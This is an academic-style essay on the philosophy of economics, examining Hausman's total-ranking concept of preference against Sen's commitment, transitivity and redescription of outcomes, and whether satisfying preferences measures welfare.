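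Hausman would say that if the farmers understood the situation and rationed, their total rankings put rationing first, and they were never in a prisoner's dilemma. He can still say that both saved more of their crops, which is a comparison in one respect. But he cannot make Sen's point that they satisfied their preferences better by not acting on them. That point requires a ranking that represents what the farmers want and can differ from the ranking that matches what they do.

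In a chapter on the apples example, Peacock argues that choosing against one's preferences is central to how Sen understands norm following. Hausman's definition rules out such a choice unless the person makes an error. Sen's defenders therefore have to show that the ordinary way of speaking, in which people do choose against their preferences, captures something Hausman's definition leaves out.

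### The reluctant juror

Ines is on a jury. The defendant stole medicine for his daughter, the evidence is overwhelming, and the law doesn't excuse theft of this kind. The other jurors have all voted guilty. Ines knows that if she votes not guilty, the jury will fail to reach a verdict and the prosecutor will drop the case. She would very much like the man to go free. But she has sworn to decide according to the law, so she votes guilty.

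A defender of Sen would say that Ines preferred an acquittal and voted against her preference. Hausman would say that she preferred to vote guilty once she took her oath into account. Both descriptions fit her vote, so we need other facts about her to choose between them.

Suppose the judge had dismissed the case because of a procedural error just before the vote. Ines would have been delighted. This seems to favour Sen, because someone who preferred a conviction would be disappointed. Hausman can answer by describing the alternatives more fully.

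- Ines likes it best if the judge dismisses the case and the man goes free.
- Next comes the man's conviction after she votes guilty.
- Last comes the man's release because she broke her oath.

This ranking explains both her vote and her delight. It also shows why "Ines preferred conviction to acquittal" is a bad summary, since she ranks conviction above one way for the man to go free and below another. A friend who relied on the summary might try to please her by writing to the newspapers in praise of the verdict, when helping with the man's appeal would please her more.

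Defenders of Sen might reply that the list describes how Ines would act and feel but misrepresents her reasoning. She thought that as a juror she was not entitled to count the man's misery at all, not that her oath slightly outweighed it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. We could test whether Ines had one by asking what she would have done if the man's story had been sadder. A sad enough story would have changed her vote if she was weighing his misery, but no story would have if she was excluding it and the law stayed the same. Hausman's ranking can represent either pattern, since it could put every outcome in which she keeps her oath above every outcome in which she breaks it. But it would record only the results of her refusal to weigh his misery, so it could not distinguish that refusal from an enormous liking for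 keeping oaths.

The defenders also face a difficulty. If nothing in Ines moved her to vote guilty, it is hard to see how the vote was her action. If something did, then arguably she had a goal after all, to keep her oath, and she pursued it. Sen denies that being moved implies having a goal, with good reason. Suppose Ines could prevent two other jurors from breaking their oaths by breaking her own. If her goal were that jurors keep their oaths, she should break hers, but someone who follows the rule "keep your oath" would not. Ines's reason concerns her own vote and her own oath, and Peacock argues that commitment is connected in this way to agent relativity, the idea that a reason can depend on whose action is in question.

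Ines's goal might instead be to keep as many of her own oaths as possible. But then she should break this one if doing so would help her keep two later, and a person who thinks an oath binds her now would refuse. So having a rule differs from having a goal, and Sen's claim that people can choose without pursuing their own goals is coherent. Ines could still have had a total ranking, since the motives behind such a ranking need not all be goals. She voted against her preference in the everyday sense but in accordance with it in Hausman's, so the two sides can agree on everything that happened in the jury room.

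### Tastes, values and ethical preferences

Economists had put moral standards inside people's preference orderings well before Hausman proposed his definition. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society. Majority voting sometimes fails to do this. Suppose one voter ranks disarmament first, then cold war, then hot war. A second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament; a third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Disarmament then beats cold war, cold war beats hot war, and hot war beats disarmament, each by two votes to one.

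In Arrow's theory, the rankings that go into such a procedure are people's rankings of social states. A social state is a complete description of who owns what, who does what work and how much society spends on public activities, including statues of famous men. A person may rank these states "by whatever standards he deems relevant". A believer in equality might rank them by how equal incomes are, and a member of the leisure class by how far his own income exceeds other people's.

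Arrow used "tastes" for a person's ranking of social states by his own direct consumption, and "values" for his ranking once he adds his general standards of equity. The second ranking isn't necessarily a moral one, because Arrow says it might include standards of "pecuniary emulation", such as a wish to be as rich as the neighbours. He also didn't think the line between the two was sharp. A man may enjoy his neighbour's well-kept lawn in almost the same way as his own, though that enjoyment has no direct weight in the market.

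Arrow used this distinction to argue that markets respond only to tastes, whereas the ranking by values, which takes in all of a person's desires, matters most for finding what is best for society. A shopper who believes in equality, for example, cannot buy a more equal distribution of income. Many people think that society should ignore preferences about matters that are none of one's business. Arrow did not claim that every value should count, but he replied that deciding which preferences to ignore is itself a value judgment. A man's dislike of factory smoke on his land is formally no different from his distaste for heathens in Central Africa.

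Arrow's usage is a precedent for Hausman's. He called a ranking that included moral standards a preference ordering, and he let the person decide which standards were relevant. But he needed this breadth because he was asking what a collective decision should take into account. Although he assumed that a chooser takes the highest-ranked alternative available, no individual chooses a whole social state, so he was not explaining why someone like Ines votes as she does. In *Consistency between tastes and values*, Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) study collective choice procedures that use a narrower input, people's tastes (their self-interested rankings), and propose a test of whether a participant is consistent.

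John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* distinguishes a person's subjective preferences from her ethical preferences. Her subjective preferences are those she actually has, which may be selfish or generous. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she makes herself take an impartial view. Harsanyi suggested that she find them by asking which arrangement of society she would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it.

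Suppose a town has three households and is considering two tax plans. The numbers give each household's utility, on a scale that lets us compare households.

| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Plan Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the woman in household 1 cares only about her own household, her subjective preference is for P. If she had an equal chance of ending up in any of the three households, she would expect a utility of 4 from P and 5 from Q, so her ethical preference is for Q. Harsanyi used this distinction to defend a form of utilitarianism on which the better society is the one with the higher average utility. The utilities come from people's subjective preferences, and their ethical preferences rank the plans by average utility.

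Harsanyi called some moral judgments preferences, but he ranked them separately from the person's other motives. He also regarded ethical preferences as preferences only in a qualified sense, since a person might only rarely take the impartial view. A defender of the broad concept can therefore cite Harsanyi for calling moral judgments preferences, but not for the idea of a single total ranking.

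Sen welcomed the second ranking but thought two were still too few. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* explains, Harsanyi's scheme gives no basis for choosing when the two rankings conflict. The woman in household 1 has one ranking that favours P and another that favours Q, and we can't tell from either how she will vote. Sen also asked where a commitment to one's neighbourhood or social class would fit. A man who joins a strike at his own expense might be acting neither for his own welfare nor from impartial concern for everyone.

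### When the obligation is lifted

A total ranking would settle how the woman votes and whether the man strikes, but it would not include their reasons. Suppose another juror, Tom, also votes guilty in the medicine case. He has no strong feelings about his oath and just likes to see thieves convicted. He and Ines both rank voting guilty above voting not guilty.

Before the jury announces its verdict, the judge tells the jurors that her instructions were wrong. A recent change in the law allows them to acquit anyone who stole to save a life. Ines is relieved and changes her vote. Tom doesn't, because he never voted guilty out of an obligation to convict. Anyone who knew only how they had ranked their options that morning would have expected them to keep voting the same way.

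Hausman could object that Ines and Tom never had the same total ranking. Strictly speaking, people rank complete states of the world, and the two jurors had always differed in how they ranked states in which the law permits an acquittal. This is correct, so a complete enough ranking would have predicted the change. But by Hausman's own account nobody has such a ranking, and an economist trying to work out the relevant part would start from something like the two identical votes. To extend the ranking to a case in which the law is different, she would have to know that Ines was acting from obligation and Tom from liking.

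Sen thinks that studying choices alone presumes too little, because there are other sources of information about what people want, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, only one of which is the person's own welfare. The judge could have learned more about these two jurors by asking each what they hoped would happen to the defendant.

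## Whether a concept this broad still explains anything

Ines voted guilty because of her oath and Tom because he likes to see thieves convicted, yet in Hausman's sense both did what they preferred. Critics could object that a concept covering both cases is empty. This objection can mean three things, and Hausman has a better answer to some than to others.

- The explanatory charge is that "she did what she preferred" is true of anyone who does anything, and so explains nothing.
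- The formal charge is that if we may describe the options as finely as we like, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity.
- The contrastive charge is that a word for both liking something and judging it right doesn't tell us which of the two is present.

### "She did what she preferred"

The objection that a concept this broad no longer explains anything resembles an old complaint about psychological egoism, the view that everyone always acts selfishly.

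1. Whenever someone acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
2. Anyone who does what she most wants to do is acting selfishly.
3. So everyone who acts voluntarily acts selfishly.

By this argument, a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger is selfish, because she wanted to give it. But the argument uses "want" in two senses. The first step, that people always do what they want, is hard to dispute if any motive counts as a want, including a sense of duty. The second, that doing what one wants is selfish, is plausible only if wanting means wanting something for oneself. Joseph Butler granted that a person's love of her neighbour is as much her own as her love of herself, but pointed out that its object is the neighbour's good. An egoist could use the broad sense throughout, but then believers in altruism would have no reason to deny the conclusion.

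Hausman's claim that people choose what they prefer resembles the first step of the egoist's argument. He avoids the egoist's fallacy because he doesn't take the second step and insists that people can prefer what does them no good. But the first step may still tell us nothing by itself.

The philosopher G. F. Schueler gives a reason to worry that a concept this broad explains nothing. In *Desire* (1995), he distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the broad sense, a desire is a pro-attitude, Donald Davidson's term for anything that inclines a person towards an action, including moral views and social conventions. A desire proper is something like a craving, an urge or a wish, and a person can act without one. Suppose Mira goes to a residents' meeting because she thinks somebody from her staircase ought to be there. She has no desire proper to go, and she spent the afternoon hoping the meeting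 would be cancelled. She does have a pro-attitude towards going, but we can say that simply because she went on purpose, so we learn nothing more about why she went.

Hausman's total ranking is closer to a pro-attitude than to a desire proper. Saying that Mira preferred to go adds little to saying that she went. It implies that she didn't go by mistake or because she wrongly believed she had no choice. Tony, who ate at Pizza Bella Napoli because he wrongly thought Pizza Vesuvio was closed, did not get what he preferred. But whenever people know their options and make no mistake, they do what they prefer.

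Hausman makes this charge against revealed preference theory. He argues that if people had preferences only among the things they choose between, economists would always explain David's choice of x the same way, by saying that he preferred x to the alternatives. Hausman's own total rankings would be just as uninformative if they ranked only actions. He avoids this by connecting a person's final preferences, which are among actions, to her preferences among the consequences and her beliefs about how likely each consequence is.

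Voting shows how the model can predict a change in choice from a change in beliefs. Gwen would most like candidate P to win, then Q, then R, but she can choose only how to vote, not who wins. The polls put Q and R level, with P far behind, so a vote for P would be very unlikely to change the result, while a vote for Q might help to keep R out. If she cares only about who wins, the model predicts that she will vote for Q. If a new poll puts P and R level and Q far behind, it predicts that she will vote for P, even though her preferences about who wins haven't changed. An economist who knew only that she had preferred voting for Q to voting for P would have expected her to vote for Q again.

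This defence works only if economists have some evidence of how Gwen ranks the candidates besides the vote they want to explain, such as her donations or what she tells her friends. They also need to limit what counts as a consequence. Suppose Gwen votes for P when he has no chance of winning. An economist could add "P loses, but I stood by him" to the list of outcomes and say that she ranks it above helping Q to win. This may well be true, and if loyalty moved her, Hausman's total ranking has to include it. But an economist who adds an outcome like this after every failed prediction is no longer predicting anything.

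Hausman's charge also seems too harsh on revealed preference theory. Saying that Eve prefers lobster to steak explains very little about one dinner, but a single ranking constrains her choices across many dinners. According to Clarke, economists who model Eve as maximizing her preferences believe roughly that her choices satisfy a version of the weak axiom that allows for ties. If Eve picks lobster over steak, but always picks steak when salad is added to the menu, the model is wrong about her.

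A strict ranking rules out most patterns of choice. With lobster, steak and salad, there are three menus of two dishes and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one dish from each menu. Only 6 of these fit a strict ranking of the dishes.

The philosopher of economics Julian Reiss has objected that the weak axiom is false, because people are inattentive, weak-willed and misinformed. Clarke replies that people who make such mistakes also sometimes fail to maximize their preferences in the everyday sense of "preference", so the objection is no reason to prefer a mentalist reading of the model. Whoever is right, a model that is false of real people can't also be empty.

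The objection that preferences explain nothing is fair when someone cites a total ranking to explain a choice that is their only evidence for that ranking. Such a ranking becomes informative when economists add to Hausman's definition the assumptions that the ranking persists from one choice to another and that people rank actions by their consequences.

### What a ranking of gambles rules out

Expected utility theory makes the connection between actions and consequences exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is roughly that under uncertainty one should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. An option's expected desirability is the sum of the desirability of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

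Suppose that Halima works for a charity that plans to dig wells in two villages. The outcomes are that both villages get a well (x), that one does (y), or that neither does (z), and she prefers them in that order. We can set u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, since the theory lets us choose the two ends of the scale. To place y between them, we look for a gamble that she ranks level with it. One contractor is certain to finish one well. Another is ambitious and will finish either both or neither. Halima is indifferent between the two contractors if the ambitious one has a 50 per cent chance of success, so

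u(y) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Now a third contractor makes an all-or-nothing bid with a 60 per cent chance of success. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is higher than 0.5. Under the theory, Halima may not choose the one certain well over this bid, even though her motives are entirely moral and she gains nothing from any of the wells.

Suppose she chooses the certain well and explains that it is wrong to gamble with other people's water. That principle also applied to the bid with a 50 per cent chance. If she had followed it then, she would have ranked the certain well above that bid, but she ranked them equally. On a narrower concept of preference, she could say that she preferred the gamble but that duty stopped her. Hausman's concept doesn't allow this, because her duty is already part of the ranking, so its breadth makes the theory more demanding here.

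This result follows from two assumptions that are weaker than the whole of expected utility theory. The first is that, between two gambles for the same prizes, Halima prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. The second is that if she prefers A to B and ranks B and C equally, she prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this second assumption as a weaker condition related to transitivity.

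What the theory forbids depends on where she placed y to begin with.

| Chance of success at which Halima ranks the gamble level with one certain well | u(y) | What she may choose when the gamble has a 60 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0.3 | Only the gamble |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | Only the gamble |
| 60 per cent | 0.6 | Either |
| 90 per cent | 0.9 | Only the certain well |

So the theory allows Halima to be as cautious as she likes about other people's water, but her caution has to be consistent from one bid to the next. If it isn't, people who treat the theory as a standard of rationality will say she made a mistake, and people who use it to predict behaviour will say the prediction failed.

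Halima's one defense is to say that the third contractor once cheated her charity, so two wells dug by him would be a different and worse outcome than two wells dug by somebody else. If that is true, her choice doesn't conflict with the theory. The formal charge is that a defense of this kind is always available.

### Maurice's holidays

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome discusses Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't make him feel like a coward, because visiting Rome is cultured. Maurice's preferences are intransitive, but he has a reason for each of them, and he doesn't seem irrational.

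A defender of transitivity can reply that Maurice has four options rather than three. He ranks them in this order:

1. staying at home without being a coward;
2. Rome;
3. mountaineering;
4. staying at home and being a coward.

This ranking has no cycle. But the same treatment works for people who do seem irrational. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He gives no financial reason. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" count as different options, Herb's preferences are transitive too, and the same method makes everybody's preferences transitive.

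Broome used this result against what he called moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself but that preferences can be irrational in combination, for example if they are intransitive. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's argument that this view is unstable. If any redescription is acceptable, no combination is irrational, and the moderate Humean becomes an extreme one who allows any preferences. If some redescriptions are unacceptable, something other than consistency has to rule them out.

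Broome's answer is that outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can let people draw as many distinctions as they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that Broome's rule would count as the same. On either proposal, Maurice's preferences are defensible if staying at home when he could go mountaineering really is cowardly, because that makes staying at home worse. Herb's are not, because his Fiat shares will earn the same whichever other shares he turned down.

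Filipović thinks that nobody can apply these rules without already knowing the answer. Suppose Maurice's reason is not cowardice but that he would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after turning down the real ones. Whether the silliness makes staying at home a different and worse outcome depends on whether Maurice can rationally care about it, which is what the rule was meant to determine. The case shows that the rule is vague, but a vague rule can still separate clear cases. Herb, for example, says that he wants only a high return, so his distaste for certain pairings doesn't matter even by his own standard.

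A defender might instead follow Davidson, who thought transitivity was part of what "preferred to" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared preference with length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, we wouldn't know what the numbers we assign to lengths meant, so we interpret our measurements to make it transitive, and we should do the same for preferences. Maurice's cycle would then show that we had misunderstood him. But a surveyor who found that rod A was longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A would check her tape measure rather than count rod A as two rods because she had compared it with two others. So even if Davidson is right, we still need limits on redescription.

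### Dreier's test

In 1996, the philosopher James Dreier tried to find a limit that Humeans could accept. He would ask whether Maurice cares how staying at home compares with the particular alternative he turned down. If Maurice doesn't care, or hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, those preferences are irrational after all.

Some people would fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is more attractive and the two are otherwise equal. She prefers the second to the third because of its green ball, and the third to the first because of its blue ball. She presumably doesn't think the first box gets worse when it stands next to the third, so she has no reason to count it as two different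 options, and her preferences remain intransitive.

Maurice does care, but this isn't enough for Dreier. Maurice says that he prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. If his preferences are transitive, he must also prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home is cowardly. Dreier calls a preference between such options non-practical. But Maurice can imagine being free of the cowardice and ask himself which he would rather do. If he would still go mountaineering, his preferences among the four options form a cycle, as they did among the three.

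Hausman can use this test because he already believes that people have preferences among outcomes they never choose between. Someone who thinks that preferences are just choices can't use it so easily. We can also roughly check Maurice's answer by watching him. If a doctor orders him to rest, staying at home is no longer cowardly, so we should expect him to stay there. If he goes mountaineering anyway, we should doubt that cowardice was his reason.

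Mamou objects that Dreier's test is unfair to Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she chooses the mountains over home, and she loves Rome even more. But given a choice between Rome and home, she stays at home, because in Rome she would feel homesick, knowing she could have stayed. Dreier's question to Maurice doesn't help her. As far as we know, she would rather ski than stay at home, whatever else was available. Yet her preferences seem as reasonable as his.

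Dreier could instead ask Mauricette whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could count as rational. But we could test only the distinction a person gives as her reason, which for Mauricette is the homesickness.

Filipović raises the more serious problem that Herb might pass Dreier's test. Herb could sincerely say that he would rather have Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault than either Volkswagen or Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Volkswagen. His preferences would then be transitive by that test, but they seem no more sensible than before.

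This is a problem for a theory of rationality. An economist who wants to predict what Herb will buy has a different problem, because his ranking is no longer a useful summary of his choices. Suppose he follows ten companies. If their shares are ten options, a ranking of them determines what he will choose from any of the 45 possible pairs. But if a share counts as a new option whenever the alternative changes, the economist has to learn his choice from each pair separately. None of these choices could then violate the axiom of transitivity, so the axiom doesn't help her predict them.

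### Who decides which differences count

Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a complete description of the options from the start. Leonard Savage, who developed one of the standard versions of the theory, required that the description "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". If someone deciding whether to eat at an Italian restaurant cares whether it serves tiramisu, her description has to include that. Mamou thinks that decision theory applies only once the options are correctly described, and that we need a separate theory of what counts as a correct description.

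Filipović replies that Herb would include his pairings from the start, since they matter to him, so the requirement doesn't rule Herb out. This is true, but the requirement still lets economists test their models. If an economist writes down three options before she observes Maurice's choices, his choices can prove her wrong. She may then add cowardice to her model, but the new model also makes predictions, for example about what Maurice will do on doctor's orders.

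Many economists solve the problem more simply by allowing preferences only among bundles of commodities. Under this restriction, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it, people can prefer an apple to a banana, but they cannot care about what is left for others or what else was available. Transitivity then rules out many patterns of preference. But Schwarz says that, as a result, economists' utility functions often misrepresent what people value. Erna, who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, would seem inconsistent.

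Hausman can't accept this restriction in general, because his total ranking has to reflect everything that motivates a person, and politeness motivates Erna. He therefore has to allow some fine distinctions between alternatives, but his definition sets no limit on how fine they can be. He advises economists to describe the alternatives only as finely as the problem requires, which leaves the decision to them.

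Filipović argues that any general solution will face a dilemma. If a person's interests determine which options count as different, they will also determine how she ranks those options, so almost none of her preferences will be inconsistent. If something else determines which options count as different, we need a theory of what people may reasonably care about, and rationality requires more than consistency. Filipović suggests avoiding the dilemma by keeping the coarse descriptions and accepting that rationality requires transitivity in some areas of life but not others.

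This suggestion fits Hausman's view of the axioms as approximations. His car buyer with a short list probably doesn't care which other car she turned down, so her preferences among the cars can satisfy or violate transitivity. Maurice's preferences violate transitivity when his options are described coarsely. The formal charge therefore succeeds against transitivity as a universal law with no limits on redescription. It fails once economists fix the options in advance, but fixing them well requires some knowledge of what people care about.

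### Liking and judging right

Even when the options are fixed and a ranking predicts people's choices, people with the same ranking can have different motives, as Ines and Tom did. At a café that serves lentil soup and bacon sandwiches, Ravi and Kate both order the soup. Ravi loves bacon but thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. Kate has no such objection but finds bacon too salty. If the café starts selling meat-free bacon that tastes just like the real thing, Ravi may well order it and Kate won't.

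The owner still learns something when she is told that both of them preferred the soup. In Hausman's model, explaining a choice by a preference means saying that beliefs and constraints were not responsible. Ravi might have ordered soup because he thought the bacon had run out, or because he couldn't afford the sandwich. To sell more sandwiches, the owner should put up a sign saying there is bacon in the first case and lower the price in the second. If her customers prefer soup, both measures are less likely to help. The broad concept of preference still distinguishes people's motives from their circumstances, but it no longer distinguishes one motive from another.

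Qualifiers can restore some of these contrasts. We can say that Ravi's partial ranking by taste puts bacon first, while his partial ranking by moral considerations and his total ranking both put soup first. This tells the owner what she needs to know about him. But a partial preference is not a preference in Hausman's sense, because a preference is total by definition. If Ravi preferred bacon, we could predict that he would order it. We can't predict this from his partial preference for bacon, so it would be clearer to call it a partial evaluation.

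The phrase "moral preference" is harder to interpret, because it could mean a partial ranking, based on moral considerations alone, or a total ranking that moral considerations decided. Suppose Kate also has slight moral doubts about eating meat, though these have never affected what she orders. Then Kate and Ravi both have a moral preference for soup in the first sense, but only Ravi has one in the second. An owner who heard that both had a moral preference for soup might expect both to order the meat-free bacon.

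We could avoid the mistake without using the word "preference" by telling her that Ravi likes bacon but ordered soup because he thinks eating meat is wrong, and that Kate ordered soup because she dislikes the taste of bacon. The qualifiers restore the contrast only because they bring back the distinction between liking something and judging it right, and we can draw that distinction without them.

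The broad word is still useful. A planner can use the word "vehicle", which covers both lorries and bicycles, on a sign that closes a road to everyone except pedestrians, though a mechanic needs to know which kind of vehicle is coming. Similarly, the owner needs only total rankings to decide how much soup to make for the same customers tomorrow. But it is a mistake to draw a conclusion from the general word that holds for only one of the things it covers. The egoist made this mistake in concluding that the kidney donor was selfish because she did what she wanted. The owner would make it too if she concluded from Ravi's preference for the soup that he wouldn't enjoy a bacon sandwich.

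## Whether satisfying such preferences makes people better off

Welfare economists, who assess policies by their effects on people's well-being, often assume that a person is better off when she gets what she prefers. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that this assumption is mistaken, even when her preferences are informed and rational.

The assumption that satisfying preferences makes people better off matters most in cost-benefit analysis. An analyst finds out how much the people who gain from a policy would pay to have it, and how much the people who lose would accept as compensation. If the first total is larger, the policy has a net benefit. The analyst treats the sums of money as a measure of preferences, and the preferences as a measure of welfare.

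In this literature, a preference counts as satisfied when the state of affairs the person prefers comes about. Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the person need not feel satisfied. On most versions of the view, she need not even know that the state of affairs has come about.

Suppose a council is thinking of reopening a railway line at a cost of £200 a year, and five residents would each pay £60 a year for it.

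- Olga would take the train to work.
- Piotr works at home, but he wants his neighbour to be able to visit her son.
- Rosa never travels by train and thinks a decent town ought to have a railway.
- Stan wants to commute by train and wrongly believes that the first one will leave before eight.
- Una is about to emigrate and will never hear whether the line reopened.

In Hausman's sense, all five prefer paying £60 to have the railway over keeping the money and going without. The analyst therefore records £300 of benefits and recommends the project. But only Olga clearly gains. Piotr may gain a little if his neighbour's happiness makes him happy. Rosa will have done what she thinks right, Stan will have wasted £60, and nothing in Una's life will change. If the neighbour would also pay for her trips, adding Piotr's £60 may count the same trips twice.

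The economists' assumption also makes self-sacrifice impossible when it is combined with Hausman's axiom of choice determination, because together they imply that a nurse who knowingly ruins her health for her patients has done the best she could for herself. That conclusion is absurd, so we must reject either the axiom or the assumption. Hausman keeps the axiom. Someone who wants to keep the assumption needs a narrower concept of preference, on which the nurse's duty can outweigh what she prefers. In the early 1980s the philosopher Mark Overvold used the possibility of self-sacrifice to argue against theories that equate a person's good with what she most wants.

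### Filtering preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think satisfying any preference makes someone better off. Most defenders of preference-satisfaction theories count only some preferences, and Fumagalli sorts these theories by how strict their requirements for preferences are. Actual-preference theories count whatever a person prefers. Informed-preference theories count preferences that she can form with accurate information and careful judgment. Ideal-preference theories count those she would have if she knew everything relevant and had unlimited powers of reasoning.

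Information would change Stan's mind about the railway. It would make no difference to Rosa or Una, who have the facts right.

Requiring still more information is also a problem, because a person who knew everything might be so different from the actual person that her preferences would be a poor guide to the actual person's good. Fumagalli also quotes an objection from Sarch (2015) that if full information includes knowing the correct theory of welfare, saying that a person's good is what she would prefer with full information tells us little.

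John Harsanyi proposed a moral filter that would exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. Writers sometimes call this laundering preferences. The filter is a strange test of what benefits the person who has the preferences, though it may be a good rule for deciding which preferences a government should serve. A spiteful man might be cheered up by his rival's bankruptcy, and he would still have that pleasure even if we refused to count it.

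The most promising filter counts only self-regarding preferences, those about a person's own life. It excludes Una's preference and probably Rosa's. Piotr's is harder to classify, and so is a father's preference that his daughter recover from an illness. Her recovery is part of her life, but it is also one of the most important things that could happen in his. We could ask what the father would prefer if he cared only about his own good, but to answer we would already need some idea of what his own good includes, which the theory was supposed to explain.

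A ranking based only on self-interest is also only a partial evaluation, and it may not match what the person chooses. Filtering preferences this way therefore brings them closer to welfare, but it gives up the all-things-considered evaluations that Hausman thinks economists need to predict choices.

Fumagalli defends the informed version. He argues that disputed cases don't justify scepticism, because in many other cases people's informed preferences concern their own lives and they know whether they got what they preferred. He also thinks a theory can allow that satisfying a preference sometimes constitutes welfare through something else, such as the satisfaction a person feels on learning of it. Both points are reasonable, but we would expect both if preferences merely tended to go along with welfare. Olga's new commute is good for her because it is shorter and she can read on the way,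 and it is hard to see what her preference for it adds.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, but that welfare economists need only treat preferences as evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

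If a customer in a shoe shop tries on several pairs and picks the size 7, for example, her choice gives the shop assistant good evidence that the size 7 fits. Her preference didn't make it fit, and if she was buying for her sister or misread the label, the assistant should draw no conclusion about her feet.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) lists three conditions under which preferences are good evidence on this account: they concern the person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts, and are free of rational flaws such as intransitivity. Olga's preference for the railway meets the first two, and nothing suggests it fails the third. Stan's fails the second, and Rosa's and Una's fail the first. An analyst who applied these conditions would count only Olga's £60, and perhaps something for Piotr, and would not recommend spending £200.

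Sarch objects that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best available. This is difficult because we normally check an instrument against something else. A shop assistant fitting shoes can feel where the customer's toes are, but an economist without a theory of welfare has nothing so definite to compare a preference with. According to Beck, Hausman doubts that anyone can state such a theory and relies instead on platitudes, such as that friendship and health are usually good for people.

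Platitudes can settle easy cases. If someone prefers a job that will isolate her and wreck her health, we have reason to doubt that her preference is a good guide. Platitudes help less when she has to choose between seeing more of her friends and earning enough to retire early, which is the kind of case where economists would most like to rely on her preference. Asking her how happy she is would provide separate evidence, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people's judgments of how satisfied they are with their lives depend on which part of life they happen to be thinking about.

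To apply the evidential view, an economist also has to know why each of the five residents prefers the railway, and their total rankings don't include those reasons.

### Purifying preferences

When preferences fail the conditions because of mistakes, Hausman recommends trying to remove the effects of those mistakes. Infante and colleagues, following his wording, call this preference purification. Many behavioural economists, who study how people depart from the standard axioms of choice, favour this approach. They want to work out what a person would have preferred with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

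An experiment with coffee mugs shows why economists might want to do this, and why it is hard. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave mugs to another group and asked whether those students would sell them back for the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 among those asked to choose and $7.12 among those asked to sell. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues say, we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

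Some mistakes are easier to identify because an objective ranking of the options can correct the person's subjective one. If two companies sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, Infante and colleagues agree that it has probably made a mistake. The household would rather pay less, so the companies can be ranked by price.

Most choices have no such check. The critics imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory containing every published fact. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations don't settle which is better for him, he still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and he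 breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices can therefore depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's do, so the variation in Joe's choices doesn't show that Joe has made an error.

Infante and colleagues accuse economists who assume otherwise of modelling a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has a complete and consistent ranking, the shell distorts it, and the economist tries to recover it. No psychological theory explains how the inner agent forms its ranking. Hausman's view makes the problem worse for him, because he does not think sound reasoning always yields a complete ranking, and when it doesn't, the economist has no such ranking to recover.

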